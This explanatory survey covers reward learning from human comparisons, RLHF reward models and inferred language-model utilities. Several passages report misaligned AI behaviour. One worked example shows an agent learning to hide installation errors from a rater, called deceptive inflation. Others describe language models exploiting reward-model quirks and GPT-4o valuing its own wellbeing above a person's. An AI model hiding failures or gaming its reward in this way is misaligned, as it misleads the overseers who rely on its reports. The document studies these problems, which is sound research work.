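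An analyst who infers the strength of preferences from response times assumes that only the utility gap affects speed. But a long description, an unfamiliar dish or distraction can slow someone down, and a bored person may quickly press the nearer button. Systematic mistakes are a harder problem. Someone who takes the top file without reading it decides very fast, and so does someone whose rule of thumb makes them confident in a wrong answer about a lottery. The analyst would conclude that both had strong preferences.

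## Reward functions learned from comparisons of behaviour

A restaurant wants a robot to carry dishes from the kitchen to the tables. Nobody can write down exactly what good service is, but Ruth can watch two short clips of the robot and pick the better one. Engineers can use such choices to train the robot, so its behaviour depends on what they infer about her preferences.

At each step, the robot's surroundings are in some state s, and the robot takes an action a that leads, sometimes by chance, to a new state s′. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a clip is a stretch of one. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives each step a number, and the return of a trajectory is the sum

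R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor. In reinforcement learning, a program searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without giving them a reward function. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and improved its policy using the current estimate of the reward. A program chose pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. A third process fitted the reward estimate to all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model with a clip's total reward as its utility and allowing a 10 per cent chance that the person answered at random. Raters needed three to five seconds per pair, and between 30 minutes and five hours per task. They could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip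 in about an hour.

The formula for the return is discounted utility with R in place of u, so a clip is a stream in the economists' sense. Christiano and colleagues didn't discount within clips, which amounts to assuming that the rater doesn't care when things happen in a clip. Clips differ from streams of payments in two ways. The analyst can't assume that more is better, because she doesn't know which steps are good. The robot also keeps acting after the clip ends, so Ruth may judge a clip partly by where it leaves the robot.

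### Potential shaping

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, with Φ = 0 for states in which the task is over. Potential shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a clip that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last states matter.

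Suppose the robot can wait in the kitchen, move to the corridor, or go from the corridor to the table, which completes the task. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 in the corridor and 0 in the kitchen and at the table.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in the kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen to corridor | −1 | 8 |
| Corridor to table | 10 | 0 |

A full delivery has the same return under both reward functions, since −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and 8 + 0.9 × 0 = 8. In general, a complete trajectory either ends in a state with potential 0 or goes on forever, in which case γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to 0. Shaping therefore changes its return by −Φ(s₀), and comparisons of complete trajectories stay the same if all starting states have the same potential.

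Shaping can change which of two clips a rater prefers. A rater who adds up the original rewards prefers the clip of the robot waiting to the clip of it moving to the corridor, and one who adds up the shaped rewards prefers the opposite. This can happen even with clips of equal length, unless the potentials at their ends cancel, as they do when the clips share a start state and an end state.

### What complete data leave open

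Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function would not affect a rater's answers, even if she compared every pair of behaviours. They assume that the analyst knows the discount factor γ and, when answers are noisy, the error model, which is a logistic curve with known precision.

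| What the rater compares | Changes to the reward that her answers can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All clips, with logistic errors | Changes to steps that can't occur |
| Complete trajectories, with logistic errors | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and changes to steps the agent can't reach |
| All clips, without errors | At least multiplication by a positive number, and changes to steps that can't occur |
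| Complete trajectories, without errors | At least the shaping above, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without errors | Exactly the shaping above, multiplication by a positive number, and changes to unreachable steps |

For the third row, whether anything else stays hidden depends on the environment. In some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero also stays hidden. Skalse and colleagues do not determine the complete list of hidden changes for the fourth row.

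Errors in choices help because, when choices follow a logistic model, how often each behaviour is chosen shows how far apart the two returns are, as well as which is larger. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the errors. It also requires repeated answers to the same question.

The strong result in the first row requires Ruth to compare clips of different lengths, and even to compare single steps with an empty clip whose total is zero. In practice both clips usually have the same length. If the analyst then adds 3 to the reward for every step, both totals rise equally and no comparison changes. But the robot now gets 3 per step for waiting, which gives a return of 30 if it waits forever, while a delivery returns only 2 + 0.9 × 13 = 13.7, so the robot never leaves the kitchen. Adding 3 to every step isn't potential shaping, because a potential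 that added a constant to every step couldn't be zero at the table.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically for this reason in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, unless they added a stopgap. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers so often make all runs of a task equally long, a setting in which adding a constant to every reward does no harm.

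### Which ambiguities change the policy

Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, because it lowers the expected return of every policy from a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the best policies either. Changing the rewards for steps that can't occur has no effect on them unless the robot is moved to a building where those steps can occur.

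Errorless comparisons are a bigger problem when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives −10 or a prize with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, but worse if it is 9. A rater who compares the outcomes without error ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 in both cases, so the rankings don't reveal which action is better. The analyst had the same problem with schools A, B and C, and the remedy is the same. Ruth has to compare lotteries over trajectories, or make errors of a known kind.

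Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, comparisons of short clips may not show which behaviour is best overall. Suppose a robot can reach the table in two steps with a penalty of 4 each, or by a one-step shortcut with a penalty of 10. A rater who compares single steps prefers the step with the smaller penalty to the shortcut. She would have the same preference if the two steps had a penalty of 9 each, although the shortcut would then be the better route.

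### When the discount factor is unknown

Shaping is harmless only if the agent uses the same γ as the shaping formula. If the corridor has a potential of −20, moving there has a reward of −19 and going on to the table has a reward of 30. With γ = 0.9, a delivery is still worth 8. With γ = 0.5, a delivery is worth 4 under the original reward but −4 under the shaped one, so a robot trained on the shaped reward stays in the kitchen. The analyst can't use complete trajectories judged at γ = 0.9 to determine which of these two rewards she has learned.

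As Knox and colleagues point out, clips of a single step can't reveal γ because they contain no later reward to discount. Longer clips can, just as streams with two payments revealed Ruth's patience. But the discounting she applies within a two-second clip may be largely unrelated to how far ahead she wants the robot to plan.

Most research on unknown discounting concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which the analyst watches someone act instead of asking for comparisons. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, even if the analyst knows γ and how the environment works. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to people who discount hyperbolically. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of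 −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, and a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After joining, the person values the rest at −16 + 15 = −1 and goes home without exercising.

An analyst might want to learn such a person's reward function and give it to a machine that discounts exponentially, and whose plans therefore stay consistent over time. Skalse and Abate prove that this can fail in nearly every environment with a time limit. Unless the person and the machine discount the next step equally, another reward function fits her behaviour just as well but leads the machine to a different policy.

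*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, the reward functions that reproduce the experts' behaviour may not include the true one. Observing several people may help narrow down the discount factors, because in the paper's experiments only a small set fitted all the experts when there were enough of them with different horizons.

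### Raters of unknown quality

Recent work on comparisons has dealt more with unknown errors than with unknown discounting. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies each difference in return by a number for the rater's reliability, which is negative for someone who tends to pick the worse clip. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, and the raters share enough of them, the answers determine the relative sizes of the differences. But the answers depend only on the product of reliability and difference, so reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's reliability leaves them unchanged. The analyst therefore has to assume that somebody is trying to pick the better clip, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

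*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets each option's reward vary around an average, with a spread that can differ between options. Pairwise choices can't determine both the averages and the spreads, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. They can be determined if we also know the probabilities that each option's reward exceeds two fixed levels. For example, if a reward is normally distributed and exceeds 0 with probability 0.84 and 1 with probability 0.5, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.

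Fitting the model also becomes a problem when the agent has several objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies comparisons with four possible answers and shows that every suitable model has a non-convex likelihood. A fitting procedure can therefore stop at a reward function that fits the data better than all similar ones but isn't the best fit overall.

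### Summed reward or regret

All this assumes that Ruth judges a clip by the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do. They compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit with one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return the agent can get from state s. Without chance or discounting, the regret of a clip is

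V*(s₀) − [total reward + V*(sₙ)].

With discounting, we multiply V*(sₙ) by γⁿ. In the restaurant, V* is 8 in the kitchen and 10 in the corridor. If the robot moves to the corridor, its regret is 8 − (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 0. If it waits, its regret is 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8. A rater who judges by regret therefore prefers moving, while one who adds up rewards prefers waiting.

Knox and colleagues prove that complete comparisons based on regret always determine the set of best policies, whether or not raters make errors and even if the discount factor γ is unknown. This is because clips with no regret rank highest, and they contain exactly the best actions. The analyst learns more from regret because the raters have already done the planning. This assumes that raters can recognize the best actions, and Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption is less plausible where people have little expertise.

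One experiment tested whether summed reward or regret better predicts which of two clips people prefer. People recruited online learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, subjects still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed.

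The regret model's advantage is real but modest. Those errors correspond to giving the subject's actual answer a typical probability of about 54 per cent with summed reward and 57 per cent with regret. Agents trained on roughly 18 to 90 comparisons reached near-optimal driving more often with the regret model. With several hundred comparisons or more, they always reached it with either model. The results come from a single map, whose rewards the subjects had learned beforehand.

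Mistaking regret for summed reward may do less harm than it seems. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where raters judge clips by regret but the analyst interprets their answers as comparisons of summed reward. If nothing depends on chance, minus the regret of a clip equals its total reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*. The analyst therefore learns a shaped version of the true reward, which has the same best policies, though comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the constant added to the reward.

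What people judge also depends on how the analyst asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, randomly assigned subjects to different versions of the delivery task. In one experiment, with about 40 subjects per group, some saw each clip's total reward and others its regret. In another, with 10 per group, subjects learned to calculate one or the other. In both experiments, the answers moved significantly towards the intended model, but in the second, only training in regret led to better learned rewards. When subjects applied their training to a new spaceship game, only those trained in summed reward still showed an effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the subjects trained in it. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

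Where chance matters, people could be judging clips by a third measure, the change in expected return, which is the total reward plus the value of the final state minus the value of the first. Suppose a clip shows someone buying a lottery ticket and winning. The clip has high regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision, but it scores well on both total reward and the change in expected return. Without chance, the change in expected return equals minus the regret, so the original delivery experiment couldn't show whether its subjects were judging decisions or results.

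### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also misjudge a clip because she can't see everything in it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call this partial observability, a term that earlier sections used for the analyst's inability to see ties. They assume that the rater forms beliefs about what happened and compares expected returns under those beliefs.

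In their main example, an agent can install software openly, install it with error messages hidden, or skip the installation, and a rater reads the log. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a success is worth 6, a failure −5 and skipping 0, and half of all attempts fail. Suppose also that hiding errors lowers the value by 3, whether or not the installation succeeds. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth −2.5.

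If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a hidden failure and a 75 per cent chance that the agent skipped the job. She values such a log at 0.25 × (−8) = −2, which is better than the −5 for an open failure. A success looks the same to her whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the agent learns to hide them. It would stop only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure behind such a log was above 62.5 per cent.

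Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent scores better by making the rater overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, where the agent gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it, for instance by printing a long log she would rather not read. They prove a result for cases where what the rater sees depends only on what happened. If training then leads to a policy that looks best to her but isn't, that policy shows at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to her.

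An analyst who knows exactly what the rater believes can sometimes correct for this. The rater's choices then determine the return of every trajectory, up to a constant and one other kind of change. Such a change must be one that some reward function could produce, and it must average to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. Suppose the rater thinks that half of all visible successes came with hidden errors. Adding 20 to the value of those successes and subtracting 20 from the rest doesn't affect any of the rater's choices, but it makes hiding errors the best policy. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best.

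In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never produced the best policy. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account produced it in three, though one of these successes was luck because the rater's answers had left the returns ambiguous. Without such ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the returns. But the method needs the probability the rater assigns to every possible course of events given what she saw, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't form such detailed beliefs in complex settings. They suggest modelling only what she expects about the features that matter to her, or letting her question the agent about what she couldn't see. Questioning the agent would help only if the analyst had a way to get truthful answers from it.

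## Human ratings of language model answers

Ruth asks a chatbot how to treat a burn, reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such picks and use them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, so it is a policy, like the robot's. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls this training method an important tool for deploying the latest systems.

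### From picks to a training score

The developers first train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and gives the answer a score, r(x, y). They usually build it from a language model. In the standard recipe, which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes, the score is the network's output at the end of the answer. If Ruth prefers y to z, the loss for that comparison is

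−log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. With scores of 2 for y and 1 for z, the reward model gives her pick a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If she had picked z, the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

The picks may come from people, from another language model instructed to judge answers, or from both. *RRC* (2026), a typical recent experiment, trained reward models with one pass through a public set of 40,500 comparisons.

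The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) still describes these two stages as a main approach to training language models after they have learned from large amounts of text. Developers usually maximize the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answer probabilities move further from those of the starting model. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the language model unchanged and show the user the highest-scoring of N answers. Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model.

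Maximizing an average score treats a language model as a lottery over answers, so it relies on expected utility. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the justification for this to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, and argues that raters satisfy essentially none of the theorem's conditions. Their preferences drift while they work, depend on context and can become intransitive when the answers are complex.

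### Text and the conditions for recovery

Chambers and colleagues don't discuss language models, but we can check the conditions of their recovery theorem against this procedure.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and a limit of 1,000 pieces per answer, there are about 10^5000 answers of the maximum length. If we treat them as separate items, no answer has others arbitrarily close to it. Local strictness then fails, because each answer ties with itself and has no close neighbours that could break the tie. Continuity also places no restriction on preferences, so Ruth's choice between two answers carries no information about any other pair. To learn from her choices, the developers need a notion of similarity between answers, which in practice comes from how the network represents text.

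Even with such a notion, text has no counterpart to "more money at every date". The theorem needs every answer to have close neighbours that everyone agrees are slightly better, and others that everyone agrees are slightly worse. Everybody may agree that a correct sum is better than a wrong one, but that doesn't give every answer such neighbours. Length doesn't provide this ranking either, since extra sentences can be useful or padding.

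The questions aren't exhaustive either, because raters compare only the answers they are shown. The admissible class contains every preference the network can represent, which may include preferences with the equivalent of peaks and troughs between the rated answers. The developers therefore rely on the training procedure to find a sensible preference among those that fit the ratings, as the analyst in the curry kitchen example relied on straight lines.

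Single picks also hide ties, which are common in text. For example, "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 102 such questions. A good reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The model with the best overall result scored 81 out of 100 on these questions.

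### Scores for unfamiliar answers

If many preferences fit the same picks, reward models with equally good results on familiar answers could disagree about unfamiliar ones. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier research that found this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies one cause, that a pick doesn't reveal which features of an answer decided it. If the more accurate of two answers about burns is usually the longer one, a reward model that favours accuracy and one that favours length will both fit the picks, but they will disagree about an answer that is long and wrong.

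Training makes such cases more likely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a language model's answers gradually diverge from those in the reward model's data, which makes the scores less reliable and easier to exploit. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this by training a language model against one reward model and scoring its answers with another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two scores measures how far the language model is exploiting quirks of the first reward model.

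Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new, and leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Some of that drop comes from the format, because the old benchmark had two answers per prompt and the new one usually has four. If its errors were independent, a reward model that ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90 per cent of the time would pick the correct answer from four only about 73 per cent of the time.

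In more informative experiments, they used reinforcement learning to train the same language model with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 50 to 69 gave similarly good results if they suited the language model. Results were much worse if the reward model had been built from a different base model or had learned from a different mix of prompts, even when its benchmark score was high. The benchmark was a better guide to performance in best-of-16 sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. This is probably because best-of-16 sampling only selects among answers the language model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can lead to new ones.

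*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes lowering the scores of answers that are unusual for the language model. Like the penalty for moving away from the starting model, this limits the damage from scores that the picks don't support. But an unusual answer loses points even if it is better.

### Gains on one prompt against losses on another

Training that improves a language model's answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked the loss on 100 test comparisons while training a language model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whether such training is worthwhile depends on how much each change matters.

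Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as an act, with prompts as the states and answers as the outcomes. If a developer's preference over language models is complete, transitive, continuous and satisfies independence, she ranks them by

V(π) = Σ over x and y of π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. This is expected utility with state-dependent utility. The rewards are unique up to one positive factor for all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt.

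Suppose language model A corrects a dangerous medical error, while model B improves the style of two other answers. A developer who values the correction at 100 and each style improvement at 0.2 should choose A. Another developer who values the correction at only 0.1 and the style improvements the same should choose B. Both would make the same pick from every pair of answers to the same prompt, so no training method that uses only those picks can choose correctly for both. Whitfill and Slocum prove their impossibility theorem using a pair of preferences like these.

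They therefore asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 amounts. This took the raters roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only picking the better answer. One rater gave a high value to replacing an error message with a full explanation of data structures, while a choice between two adequate definitions of "nuclear family" received a low value. In training, the difference between the two answers' rewards has to match the stated amount, which assumes that utility is linear in money.

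The table compares ordinary DPO with a version that uses the sums.

| Measure | Picks only | Stated sums |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the language model the rater prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Gives the preferred answer on new comparisons | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
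| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most persuasive because they come from an experiment in which two language models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say directly which model they preferred. The next three rows suggest that the sums shift effort from style to more important differences without producing many more preferred answers overall. In a simulation with known true rewards, using their sizes gave an average reward 50 per cent higher than using only their signs.

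The raters never paid anything, however, and people may state sums they wouldn't actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum also report that a model trained on the sums predicted new sums with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on picks. This comparison favours the first model, because only that model was trained on sums.

### Other sources of intensities

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out that if one user follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares each pair many times, the choice frequencies determine her utilities up to a constant. Whitfill and Slocum object that raters would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The two frequencies would be nearly equal although the stakes differ enormously, as in the example where Ruth could have an extra dollar with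 her fish. Real data sets also seldom contain the same pair twice.

Their further argument against Bradley–Terry, that the stated sums don't follow a logistic distribution, is weaker. The model describes errors in repeated choices from one pair, and how the sums vary between pairs depends on which pairs the raters happened to see.

Lotteries make it possible to infer how strong a rater's preferences are from her choices alone. The impossibility theorem covers only comparisons of answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't rule out learning intensities from choices that involve several prompts. A rater could choose between a guaranteed improvement in style, worth 0.2, and a chance p of the medical correction, worth 100. If she maximizes expected utility, she switches at p = 0.002. Lotteries over answers to one prompt wouldn't be enough, because they don't determine the scale for each prompt,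 just as bets on the weather didn't determine Ruth's utility scale for each state.

Such small probabilities are risky to use. If the rater weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula with γ = 0.60, she switches at a probability of about 0.00003, and a developer who assumes expected utility would value the medical correction at more than 6,000 instead of 100. It would be better to compare the correction with something closer to it in importance and work down in steps. Whitfill and Slocum list ratings from lottery choices as future work.

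### Many raters and one score

The choices usually come from many people, but the reward model gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is rating it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

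In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that information about grants for poorer students has a value of −1 for the 80 per cent of users who find it a nuisance and 20 for the rest, whom it helps. Its average value is 3.2, but answers that include it win only 20 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

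Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even when the majority prefers the answer with higher average utility in every pair. Suppose 51 per cent of raters rank three answers a, b, c, and 49 per cent rank them b, c, a. If the first group cares much more, a has the highest average utility, and a majority also prefers it to each of the others. But b gets the highest score, because it wins 74.5 per cent of its comparisons on average and a wins only 51 per cent.

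Borda count orders answers correctly by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer and that variation meets a mild condition. In general, even unlimited comparisons can't determine which answer has the highest average utility. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, because someone who likes one answer best can help it by voting against its closest rival, even when she thinks the rival is better than the answer it is compared with.

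As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested these models on a data set in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of pairs scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 per cent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. That share fell to 13.4 per cent with one of the new models when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1 per cent of the predicted range. The new model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model. However, the researchers did not train chatbots with these scores.

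### How much average utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure the loss from combining everyone's picks. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted language model could achieve to the average utility that the training method achieves. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and she picks x over y with probability σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]), so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

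If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens for large gaps in utility, so a preference ten times as strong can have much less than ten times the effect on a pick. Suppose β is 5 and 19.9 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer, while the rest get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other answer. The minority almost always picks a, and the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time, so a wins half its comparisons. The other answers also win half of theirs, so the comparisons give no way to tell a from the others, although its average utility is 0.199 and theirs is 0.080.

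| β | Chance of picking the better answer when the gap is 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a reward model, without a penalty for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When training must also keep the language model close to its starting point, the worst case for reward models grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which users compare answers a and b almost only with a popular answer c. The large majority finds a mildly useful, but a tiny minority loves b, which gives b a slightly higher score than a. The starting language model almost never writes c, so training can only make it write a or b, and the higher score leads it to write b.

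Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. It looks for a language model whose answers users prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any other permitted model. The method's distortion equals the lowest possible value in the table, regardless of which pairs users compare or the starting point.

These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. The exponential result also requires the rated answers to differ greatly from those the starting language model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward models can be when the two sets of answers match.

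Raters in these studies never choose between menus, such as an assistant that gives one draft and one that offers three, so the data can't show whether people would rather choose for themselves.

### A language model's own choices

Researchers can also treat a language model as the one who chooses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. Each had to reply with only A or B. The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and chose informative pairs as they went along. They then gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with average μ and variance σ², so that

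P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The larger language models fitted this formula better. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

Mazeika and colleagues also offered language models lotteries, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference was smaller for larger models, including when the probabilities were unstated, as with a future election. This comparison is a useful check on preference intensities because it tests whether the gaps between the outcomes' utilities, which were estimated from choice frequencies, also predict choices under risk.

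The utilities inferred for OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to make one Japanese life worth about ten American lives, and to put GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted the utility of N units of each good by a·ln(N) + b. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. An error of only 0.7a in Δb would about double or halve the rate, so the ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the figure of ten to one.

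The findings about patience need more caution. The language models chose between 1,000 dollars now and another sum up to 60 months later. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o discounts hyperbolically, but they assume that utility is linear in money. The data also fit exponential discounting, as Fishburn and Rubinstein's result would suggest. For example, if a language model is indifferent between 1,000 dollars now and 1,000 dollars plus 50 for each month of delay, its choices fit hyperbolic discounting with linear utility. They fit a constant monthly discount factor of 0.99 equally well if each extra 50 dollars multiplies utility by 1/0.99.

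It is also unclear how stable the preferences are. If a language model always replied A, averaging over both orders would make it seem indifferent between all outcomes, even though it was only following a habit. This is less of a worry for larger language models, which Mazeika and colleagues found were more consistent when the wording or order changed. Yet GPT-4o may answer no when someone asks it directly whether it values one country's people above another's. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, even the largest language models chose the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

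*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on the same method to study views about education, and describes whether AI systems have values at all as still under debate. The low rate of cycles can't settle this, because a fixed answering rule could also produce consistent choices.
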